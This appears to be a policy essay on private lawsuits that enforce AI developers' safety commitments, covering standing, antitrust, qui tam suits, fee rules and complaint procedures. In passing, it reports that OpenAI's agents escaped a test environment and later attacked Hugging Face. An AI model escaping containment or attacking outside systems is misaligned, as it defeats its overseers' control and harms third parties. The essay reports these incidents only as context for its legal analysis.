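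An earlier lawsuit over a feared global catastrophe failed. In 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. In 2010, when the collider was already running, an appeals court ruled that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear.

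California courts can also decline to hear a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if it would make them do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a state appeals court refused to hear a claim that nursing homes were giving patients less than the legal minimum of 3.2 hours of nursing a day. The judges thought the health department was better placed to apply the rule. Supervising AI research would be harder than checking nursing hours, so courts may well refuse to do that too. But another state appeals court allowed a similar staffing case to proceed in 2012, so judges can choose whether to hear such claims.

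The main reply is that courts judge technical safety all the time, even where an industry has no standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and missed the weather reports. Most tugboat companies did not supply radios then. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugboats' owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a musician who lost her forearm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The jury had found the drug's warning label inadequate, even though federal regulators had approved it.

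These cases support suits over particular precautions more than they support a freeze. In both, the harm had already occurred and the court awarded money. Levine's lawyers could show that at least 20 earlier patients had lost limbs in similar circumstances, but there is no comparable record for the most serious AI risks. A freeze ordered by mistake would also deprive the public of whatever the next models could do, while a mistaken damages award costs a company money.

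Courts have occasionally acted before anyone could prove harm. In the 1970s the Reserve Mining Company was dumping 67,000 tons of mining waste a day into Lake Superior, and nobody knew whether the asbestos-like fibres in it would cause cancer in people who drank the water. The trial judge ordered the plant, which employed about 3,000 people, to shut immediately. An appeals court suspended the order two days later. In 1975 it ruled that the evidence did not show harm was likely, but that the concern was reasonable and the company had to stop dumping in the lake within a reasonable time. A judge in the AI case could similarly refuse the freeze and order the developers to fix their test environments by a deadline.

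Judges can also examine how a developer makes decisions, which doesn't require them to settle the science. The law professor Eric Johnson suggested this for the collider in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). A court could ask whether the people vouching for the project's safety depended on it for their careers, and whether they kept changing their reasons. In an AI case, a judge could look at whether the safety team finished its tests before the release date and whether managers overruled it. Courts seem able to do this, and it would have caught the missing cyberattack test, though it would not settle whether anyone should build superintelligence.

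### Will developers promise less?

Lawsuits can make a developer more careful. After Florida asked a court to restrict OpenAI's work on new models, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, Tuoi Tre News reports. But OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment again in September, so the motion may have had little effect on the decision to pause.

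Developers can also respond by making fewer specific promises. Suppose a framework contains 40 of them, and the developer has a 2% chance each year of accidentally breaking each one, so it should expect 0.8 breaches a year. If every breach led to a suit that cost $10 million to defend, the expected legal cost would be $8 million a year, which is trivial for a company with $20 billion in sales. But if each breach also carried a 10% chance of an injunction that delayed a model at a cost of $1 billion, the expected cost would rise by $80 million a year. On these invented figures, the threat of a delayed release gives the company's lawyers a much stronger reason to make its promises vague than the legal bills do.

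The best-known example of such a retreat involved Nike. In the 1990s critics accused the company of tolerating low pay and dangerous conditions in the Asian factories that made its products. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the defence contained false statements. Although he had lost no money, he could sue because Proposition 64 had not yet passed.

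California's highest court ruled 4–3 for Kasky in 2002. It held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less than political speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to help sell its products. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding it. Nike settled that September by promising $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factories, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

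Nike held back its next corporate responsibility report and blamed the California ruling. It had a reason to exaggerate the ruling's effect, since it was asking the Supreme Court to overturn it, but the public did lose access to that report. In 2005 Nike published another, which named more than 700 factories, a level of detail that was new for the industry. By then the case was over and Proposition 64 had barred people like Kasky from suing, so it is impossible to say how long Nike would have held back its reporting if the legal risk had remained.

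AI developers have also weakened their commitments, though they have mostly given other reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a new model, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

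Neither company publicly cited legal exposure as a reason for these changes. A company might not admit to that motive, but the dates at least partly support the competition explanation. The two 2025 changes came before California passed SB 53, when hardly anyone could have sued over a framework. The timing of the 2026 change is more suspicious because it came less than two months after the duty to follow one's framework took effect.

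There is better evidence that legal duties affect how companies organise their promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The company can put what it is sure it can do in the enforceable document and its ambitions in the voluntary one. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is as hard to enforce as the voluntary policy. It calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but, according to EconoTimes, has no mandatory timeline or sanction.

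Lawsuits may also discourage frank warnings. The nonprofits' complaint draws on interviews, blog posts and a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". A cautious lawyer who read the complaint would advise executives to stop giving probabilities of disaster. Securities law, however, encourages companies to disclose risks. Anthropic made its statement about insurance in a registration document for selling shares to the public, and investors can sue if such a document leaves out a serious risk.

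A duty to publish limits how far a developer can retreat. Nike could stop reporting, but a large frontier developer in California must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and uses outside evaluators. If it materially changes the framework, it must also publish a justification, so the public can see any weakening. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts those that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. But a private plaintiff who called the same statement a fraudulent business practice would not have to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone.

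The duty is better at stopping developers from saying nothing than at stopping them from being vague. The developer in the opening example could replace its promise of an outside test with a statement that it considers outside testing where appropriate. That statement would still describe its approach, but the developer could do almost anything afterwards without breaking it.

### Suing developers for slowing down

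Outsiders can also sue to stop developers from cooperating on safety. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They called the exchange an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Eastman (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* that the plaintiffs believe the coordination began months earlier.

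The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and four executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily made one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot proceed with an antitrust case merely by alleging that competitors behaved alike. If the subscribers find evidence of an agreement, however, the companies' concern for safety may not be a valid defense. In 1978 the Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that competitors cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

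Successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. In a hypothetical case where 20 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a slowdown made the service 5% less valuable, their yearly loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million. With that much money at stake, a developer's lawyers would take even a weak case seriously.

The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the suit as a defence of safety, saying that profit-seeking companies should not control safety through private agreements. Amodei had suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Congress might not grant an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one (Huamani,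 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The subscribers' suit also makes the nonprofits' case harder to settle. If the five developers settled by jointly promising to slow down, their agreement would be much like the one the subscribers call illegal. A court order would be safer for them because they would be obeying a judge rather than making a deal with competitors.

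## Which rules would admit useful suits and stop harmful ones?

The nonprofits and the subscribers both had to rely on laws that legislators wrote for other purposes. A legislature that created a new right to enforce safety commitments could choose who may sue, over which duties, for what remedy and at whose expense. Governments have already tried most of these options in other fields, and nearly every rule that stops harmful suits also stops some useful ones.

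### Competitors and approved bodies

The European Union mostly keeps competitors out of its collective lawsuits. Under the Representative Actions Directive, a 2020 law that took effect in June 2023, organisations approved by a member state can sue businesses that break any of several dozen EU laws, including the AI Act. To sue outside its home country, an organisation must be a nonprofit with at least a year of public work for consumers, publish its funding sources, and be independent of businesses that would gain from the suit.

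An approved organisation can ask a court to stop a breach without proving that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. This avoids both the injury test in American federal courts and the lost-money rule in California. But the breach must harm, or be one that may harm, consumers as a group. A charity could probably show this for a chatbot that deceives its users, but it would have more trouble with a developer that skipped a cyberattack test.

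When an organisation seeks compensation for consumers, the directive also bars the defendant's competitors from funding the case. A judge with justified doubts can demand a list of the funders, order the organisation to refuse the money, and dismiss the case if necessary. This rule covers only suits for compensation. In suits for an order to stop a breach, the directive relies on its general requirement of independence. This is a problem for AI because a rival would gain more from an order that delayed a model than from compensation paid to the model's users.

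An approved body has already taken an AI developer to court. In May 2025 a German consumer organisation asked the higher regional court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused the same month, after a preliminary review found the plan lawful. Meta had to defend itself, but it did not face a long trial or a search through its files.

The weakness of an approved list is that groups depend on whoever approves them. France lets approved associations take part in corruption cases. In June 2023, a Paris court cancelled the approval of one of them, Anticor, because the prime minister had renewed it while recording doubts about the group's independence and its openness about a large donor. The government did not restore the approval until September 2024, after more litigation. During part of that time, the justice minister was facing a case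 that Anticor had helped to start. The court's concern about the donor was reasonable, but the dispute left Anticor needing approval from a government it criticized.

Barring competitors from suing would keep out well-informed rivals. The rule would also have to define competitors' allies, which is hard in AI. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, has invested in Anthropic and supported many AI safety groups through his foundation. If the rule excluded groups funded by anyone with a stake in a rival developer, some of the best-informed charities could not sue OpenAI. But a rival's investors could still fund lawsuits if the rule covered only the company itself.

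A milder rule would require plaintiffs to disclose who is funding them. In 2022 Colm Connolly, then chief judge of the federal trial court in Delaware, began ordering plaintiffs to name outside funders with a financial stake in the result. When he made inquiries, he found patent cases in the names of people, including the owner of a food truck, who knew little about the lawsuits and had left the decisions to a consulting firm. But a rival that wants to delay a competitor could donate money for a suit without taking a share of the winnings, so a disclosure rule for AI suits would have to cover gifts.

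Such a rule would also need narrow limits. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors, because it burdened people's freedom to associate. A judge could instead ask privately only whether any AI developer, or anyone acting for one, paid for the case. That would address OpenAI's reasonable worry about hidden funding without letting the company demand a charity's messages to legislators.

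### How well do officials screen private suits?

A rule can have an official screen each suit instead of excluding a whole class of plaintiffs. Relators in California and charity plaintiffs in England need permission before suing, while the Clean Water Act gives officials 60 days' notice and a chance to take over. The False Claims Act gives officials more power after a suit begins than the Clean Water Act does, and researchers have studied it more closely than the permission systems.

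The False Claims Act, a Civil War statute that Congress strengthened in 1986, lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Corporations can sue too, and the Federal Bar Association's *The Modern Relator* (2022) lists competitors among the newer kinds of plaintiff. The act could already apply to an AI developer that sold models to the government and lied about testing them. But because it protects public money, it would not cover a promise unconnected to a government payment.

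The plaintiff files the complaint secretly and gives a copy only to the Justice Department. The department has 60 days to investigate and can ask a judge for more time. It may then take over the case, let the plaintiff continue alone, or ask the judge to dismiss it. A successful plaintiff receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over, and 25% to 30% if it does not. Congress made the second reward larger so that people would still sue when officials refused to take the case for political reasons.

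Secrecy reduces d, a plaintiff's gain from burdening the defendant, because the suit begins without publicity or private discovery. But the secrecy can last for years. Li (2025), in *Government Control over Qui Tam Suits and Separation of Powers*, cites a case in which the government obtained 18 extensions and waited eight years to join. If an AI safety suit stayed secret that long, the model would be obsolete before the public heard of the breach.

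The best evidence on these plaintiffs comes from more than 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom, 2012) used them to test two common complaints, that professional plaintiffs dominate the system and that specialised lawyers cause its excesses. It mostly rejected both. People who sued repeatedly won less often than first-time plaintiffs but recovered much more when they won. Specialised law firms won more often than inexperienced ones and exposed larger frauds.

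His findings on competitors are less reassuring. Tushnet (2012) reports in *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* that competitors often succeeded but recovered little, which Engstrom thought might support the concern that they sue as part of wider business disputes. A small recovery does not make a case worthless, though. Mark A. Strauss Law, a firm that seeks whistleblower clients, gives the example of Island Industries, an American maker of sprinkler parts that sued its competitor Sigma over evaded import duties. Island won at trial, and a federal appeals court upheld the judgment in 2025. The same evasion had harmed both the public, by costing the Treasury money, and Island, by letting Sigma undercut it.

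*Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Engstrom, 2013), a second study of the same suits, examined how the department screened them. The department joined about a quarter of the suits. Roughly 90% of those recovered money, compared with about 10% of the suits it declined. The joined suits brought in about $24 billion, or 94% of the total recovered.

The department may choose good cases, or its help may turn ordinary cases into winning ones. Engstrom found signs that the department can recognise merit, and little evidence that party politics affects its choices. But the department was about 7 percentage points less likely to join a suit against a Fortune 100 company, other things being equal. It might have feared large companies' lawyers or political influence, or plaintiffs might have brought weaker claims against rich defendants. Either way, a charity suing one of the largest AI developers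 should not count on an official to join.

Officials have rarely used their strongest power, which is to force a suit to end. Engstrom found that the department had done this in none of 460 randomly sampled suits. Li reports a later count of 58 dismissals in more than 3,000 suits between 2018 and 2023, or less than 2%. Plaintiffs dropped many cases after the department declined to help. But about 40% of the declined suits in Engstrom's sample went on to further litigation, so a plaintiff who mainly wanted to burden a company could usually continue.

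The Supreme Court has since confirmed, in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), that the department can have a suit dismissed over the plaintiff's objection even if it declined to join at the start, as long as it joins later. The Court said judges should nearly always agree to the dismissal if the department gives a reasonable argument that the case's burdens outweigh its benefits.

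A recent case shows how this power could block a useful suit. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported problems with the trial to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day. She sued under the False Claims Act, alleging among other things that Pfizer had submitted false data. The government at first let her pursue the case alone, but later joined it to seek its dismissal, saying that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would force agencies to spend too much on discovery.

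On November 13, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026). The government may have been right about the merits, since the trial judge had already dismissed an earlier version of Jackson's complaint. But an official with the same power over AI suits could end one because it conflicted with the government's AI policy. As with California's relators, the official might also be judging a challenge to the government's own decisions.

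The department also has more suits to screen. People filed a record 1,297 in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) reports that nearly half of the filings since 2024 came from "data miners", outsiders who search public data for signs of fraud. Many appear to use AI to write long complaints with citations. Gejaa Gobena, a former federal fraud prosecutor who now works at a private law firm, told Bantz he thought the government was "getting overwhelmed". The same AI tools could compare every sentence of a developer's safety framework with everything else the developer publishes. That would help a charity with two employees, but it would also make weak complaints almost effortless to write.

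To try to keep out people who add nothing, the act lets only the first person to report a fraud sue over it, and a plaintiff who relies on public information must usually add something important of their own. Applying that public-information rule to safety commitments would be a mistake. The Midas Project based its accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex on documents that anyone could read, and nobody else had taken the breach to court.

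An official's refusal also should not end every case. TAF Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers, reports in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* that suits the department had declined produced 42.9% of the money from private suits that year. Two judgments still on appeal account for most of that, including one for $1.6 billion against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. Without them, the share falls to about 12%, which is still too much to treat every declined case as worthless.

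Some judges doubt that Congress can let private people sue for the government. A Florida trial judge ruled in 2024 that such suits under the False Claims Act violate the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers. On September 1, 2026, a federal appeals court reversed the ruling because a private plaintiff holds no continuing office (the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions*, 2026). The court sent two other arguments, about the President's control over law enforcement, back to the trial judge. In *Polansky*, three Supreme Court justices said there were substantial arguments against such suits. The Court needs four votes to accept a case.

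Those arguments concern the President's powers, so they threaten a federal AI law more than a state one. California could let relators enforce SB 53 in its own courts regardless of what the Supreme Court decides about the False Claims Act.

### Limiting the duties and the prize

A legislature could let outsiders sue, but only over duties that a court can check, such as publishing a framework or commissioning a promised outside test, and leave the adequacy of safeguards to officials. A charity with strong evidence that a developer's safeguards were useless then couldn't sue over them, and developers would have another reason to keep their promises vague.

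Duties that are easy to check can also attract trivial suits. Since 2004, California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) has let employees sue their employers for penalties that the state could collect. Employers faced large claims for harmless mistakes, so within the first year legislators barred most suits over missing workplace notices and late filings. A right to enforce AI frameworks would need a similar exception, for instance when a developer publishes a report two days late but hides nothing.

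In 2024 California reformed PAGA again as part of a deal in which business groups withdrew a qualified ballot measure to repeal it. Employees can now sue only over the kinds of violations they have personally suffered, with an exception for some legal aid groups. An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before it received a notice or a request for records owes at most 15% of the penalty. One that takes those steps within 60 days of a notice owes at most 30%. Courts can now order an employer to change its practices, and the employees' share of the penalties rose from 25% to 35%.

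PAGA's limits on penalties would adapt well to AI. A developer that audited its own compliance and corrected what it found would risk $150,000 under SB 53 instead of $1 million, which would give it a reason to look for breaches before anyone sues. But PAGA's requirement of a personal injury would bar nearly every AI safety charity from suing.

It is too early to say whether the reform worked. It applies to notices sent from June 19, 2024, and employees still send thousands a year. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether weak claims have become rarer. Employees must notify the state before they sue under PAGA, but in 2016 California's Legislative Analyst's Office reported an official estimate that the state had reviewed or investigated fewer than 1% of the notices. If a screener has no staff to review claims, screening delays every plaintiff without stopping weak suits.

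What a plaintiff can win matters as much as the duty the suit enforces. If the only remedies are an order to comply and a penalty paid to the public, nobody can get rich by suing. England's experience supports limiting remedies in this way. For centuries English law paid private informers a share of the fines, and Li describes how some took money from defendants to lose on purpose, or sued in distant courts so that defendants would pay to avoid the journey. Parliament abolished the last of these suits in 1951.

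However, banning damages can also deter useful suits. In the earlier example, the rival with a strong claim stood to gain $17 million from a suit that cost $10 million, but only $5 million of that gain came from burdening the developer. Without damages, the rival would not sue, even though its claim was good. If the developer had to repay the rival's legal costs when the rival won, the rival would sue whenever its chance of winning was better than one in two. So a ban on damages works better with fee shifting.

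Bounties also help compensate employees, who may lose a career by speaking out. California could pay them for information without letting them sue, just as the Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report fraud to it. But 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $300,000, which is less than many senior AI researchers earn in a year.

The type of order matters just as much to a rival. An order to run a test within 30 days might cost the developer a few million dollars, while an order to withdraw the model until it passed could be worth far more to a competitor than any damages. A legislature could let outsiders request the test but allow only the attorney general to request withdrawal. That would greatly reduce d. But if the test then showed that the model could attack hospitals, the charity that had forced the developer to run it would have to wait for the attorney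 general to seek the model's withdrawal.

### Costs, early dismissal and secrets

California's rules on legal fees already favor public-interest plaintiffs over commercial rivals. Under section 1021.5 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, a court can order the losing side to pay the legal fees of a plaintiff who enforced an important public right. Judges compare the cost of the case with the plaintiff's expected financial gain. A charity with no financial stake would normally qualify if it won, while a rival developer that expected to gain $50 million in sales probably would not.

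California judges can also raise the award to reflect the risk of losing. In the earlier example, a judge could multiply the charity's $5 million in costs by 1.67 to give it the $8.3 million it needed to break even. Federal judges applying environmental statutes have not been able to do this since the Supreme Court barred it in *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992).

England instead limits what an organisation can lose by challenging a public body's environmental decision. If the challenge fails, the organisation normally pays no more than £10,000 of the other side's costs, but if it succeeds, it can usually recover no more than £35,000 of its own. That sum works for a short hearing about whether an official followed the law, but it would cover very little of a multimillion-dollar case against an AI developer.

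Early dismissal protects defendants from mounting legal bills. Since 1992, California has let people who are sued over their public statements ask the judge to examine the evidence at the start. Discovery stops, and the plaintiff must show a probability of winning. Companies began to use the procedure against consumer and environmental groups, and in 2003 the legislature exempted some suits brought solely in the public interest. The exemption applies only if the plaintiff seeks nothing for itself that the public would not also get, and if the case costs the plaintiff more than its own stake would justify.

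That exemption could help a judge sort plaintiffs in AI cases without guessing at their motives. An independent charity would qualify, but a rival usually would not, because it would expect to gain sales. The rival could still sue, but it would have to show its evidence first. A charity secretly funded by a rival would qualify unless someone discovered the funding.

Another California law, Proposition 65, lets private groups sue businesses that expose people to listed chemicals without a warning. For most such claims, the group must first certify that it consulted someone with relevant experience who reviewed the facts, and send the supporting information to the attorney general. Groups still send thousands of notices of intent to sue each year, so the requirement has hardly discouraged them. It is better at stopping claims with no factual basis than at stopping trivial ones. A similar rule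 for AI would also favour rival developers, because they employ many of the people qualified to review the facts.

Requiring a bond can deter suits meant to delay a competitor. In federal court, a plaintiff who wants a temporary order usually has to post a bond to compensate the defendant if it turns out to have been wrongly restrained. Suppose an order would cost a developer $100 million and benefit its rival by $50 million. If the rival had to post a bond for the full loss, it would profit on average only if it had a better than even chance of winning. A charity could not raise $100 million however strong its case. But federal judges often require little or no bond from environmental groups, and a judge could do the same for an AI charity once satisfied that no competitor was behind it.

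Courts can also protect a developer's secrets from a rival. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), a federal appeals court approved an order that kept Symantec's trade secrets from a competitor's in-house lawyer, whose job included advising on competition. The order let an independent consultant examine them instead. Such orders prevent leaks, but the defendant still has to find and hand over documents. A court-appointed expert who checked only whether the promised test took place would reduce that work as well.

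A narrower search, though, will find less by accident. Musk's lawyers obtained Greg Brockman's private notes through ordinary discovery. An expert visiting OpenAI only to check one test would not have seen them.

### Rights short of a lawsuit

Since 2003, approved consumer bodies in Britain, such as Which? and Citizens Advice, have been able to make a "super-complaint" about a market they think significantly harms consumers. The competition regulator must publish a reply within 90 days, saying what it will do and why. It does not have to act, and the complaint does not force any company to hand over documents.

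Super-complaints have sometimes led to large changes. In 2005 Citizens Advice complained about payment protection insurance, which lenders sold with loans and which was often useless to the borrower. The regulator replied on time and opened a study, and a broader investigation followed. Lenders eventually repaid customers more than £38 billion, but this took more than a decade and was also the result of court rulings and action by other regulators. In 2015 Which? complained about misleading supermarket offers, and the regulator replied that the problems were real but less widespread than people might think.

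In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. If California had been required to answer the group within 90 days, the attorney general's response would have been due in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even if he had agreed with OpenAI's reading of its framework, every developer would have learned what the framework's wording required, and the public would have learned whether anyone had looked at the evidence.

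Replying to a complaint could also harm an investigation by warning the company. British regulators can handle this by announcing a formal inquiry without revealing the evidence, and California could let its attorney general do the same. If anyone could demand a reply, AI-written complaints might soon take up the office's time. Requiring groups to get approval before they can demand a reply is more acceptable than requiring approval to sue, because an unapproved group would lose only the guaranteed reply.

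The EU's AI Act contains two weaker rights. One lets a "downstream provider", a company that builds an AI system around a general-purpose model, complain to the Commission's AI Office that the model's developer has broken the act. The hospital network in the opening example would probably qualify if it had built its records system around such a model, but the charity would not. A rival might also qualify, because the act's definition includes companies that build systems on their own models. The act sets no deadline for an answer, so a complainant could wait indefinitely.

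The second right belongs to a scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. Panel members have expertise that most charities lack, and they must be independent of AI developers. Yet the Commission chooses them, and outsiders can only try to persuade them to send an alert. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began in August 2026, so there is little record yet of how either procedure works.

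A right to complain is stronger when a court can review an official's refusal to act. American campaign finance law works this way. Anyone can file a complaint with the Federal Election Commission. If the commission dismisses the complaint or does nothing for 120 days, the complainant can ask a federal court to review the dismissal or delay. If the court finds it unlawful, the commission has 30 days to comply with the ruling. If the commission doesn't comply, the complainant can sue the alleged offender directly.

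In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let a group of voters use this procedure because the agency's decision had deprived them of information they said the law entitled them to. An AI statute could similarly give the public a right to see frameworks and test results. If a developer then refused to give a charity those documents, the charity would have a more concrete injury than the distant risk of a catastrophe.

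The procedure has produced at least one lawsuit that the agency would not bring. In 2018 Giffords, a gun control group, complained that the National Rifle Association (NRA) had illegally coordinated its spending with candidates. In 2021 a federal judge found the agency's delay unlawful and, after the agency failed to act within 30 days, let Giffords sue the NRA. But that same year a federal appeals court held that judges cannot review a dismissal if the commissioners based it even partly on their discretion over which cases to pursue. Officials can therefore often escape review by mentioning limited resources. To prevent this, a legislature would have to state that courts can review those reasons too.

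### Four plaintiffs under four designs

The first design in the table is SB 53 as it stands. Under open standing, anyone can sue for damages or any court order, and each side pays its own lawyers.

Screened standing combines several of the rules above. Outsiders can sue only over serious breaches of duties that a court can check, and only after giving the attorney general 60 days to take over. They can win an order to comply and a penalty that goes to the public. Every plaintiff must tell the judge privately whether a developer is paying for the suit. Charities and former employees recover their costs if they win. A rival can also sue, but it cannot see the developer's secrets, and it pays both sides' costs if it loses.

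Under the last design, only the government can sue the developer. Anyone approved to complain gets a public answer within 90 days, and a court can order the official to reconsider an unreasonable refusal.

| Plaintiff | Officials only | Open standing | Screened standing | Complaint with a duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | Can pass on evidence and lobby | Sues even over a weak claim if delay is valuable enough | Sues only over a strong claim, if the rules keep its gain from delay small | Probably not approved, but can still pass on evidence |
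| Charity secretly funded by a rival | Can pass on evidence and lobby | Sues on the rival's behalf | Gets a charity's easier terms until someone finds the money | Can take up an official's time, but cannot impose discovery on the developer |
| Independent charity | Can complain, with no right to an answer | Can sue but usually cannot afford to | Can sue over a missing test, but not over poor safeguards | Gets reasons, but no test unless the official acts |
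| Former employee | Can report a breach; can sue only over retaliation | Can sue, but at great personal cost | Can sue with inside evidence, but receives no reward | May need an approved group to file the complaint |
| Where the design fails | The official is captured, mistaken or too busy | The richest plaintiff has the most to gain from a bad suit | A rival hides its funding, or the developer makes its promises vague | The official gives a plausible excuse and does nothing |

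Screened standing depends most on the rule about hidden funding. Suppose burdening the developer is worth $5 million to a rival, each side's lawyers cost $10 million, and the loser pays both bills. Suing openly is worthwhile for the rival only if its chance of winning is above three in four. A claim with a one in ten chance would cost it $18 million on average. If the rival instead secretly pays a charity's $5 million bill to bring the same weak claim, and is repaid if the charity wins, its expected cost falls to $4.5 million, which is low enough to make the suit worth funding.

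A penalty for concealment could close that gap. If a rival had to pay the developer's $10 million in costs when caught, even a one-in-ten chance of being caught would raise its expected cost to about $5.5 million, which is more than it stood to gain. But if delay was worth $50 million to the rival because the court could halt a release, it would take the risk, so the funding rule works only if the limits on remedies also work.

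Former employees are the hardest of the four to classify because they may join a competitor, start a charity or keep shares that would lose value in a lawsuit. Under screened standing, a researcher who had moved to a rival could sue on an employee's terms with the rival's money, so the judge would have to ask about funding in that case too. A researcher who had not found another job would have the best evidence but the least money, and the right to recover costs after winning might come years too late to help.
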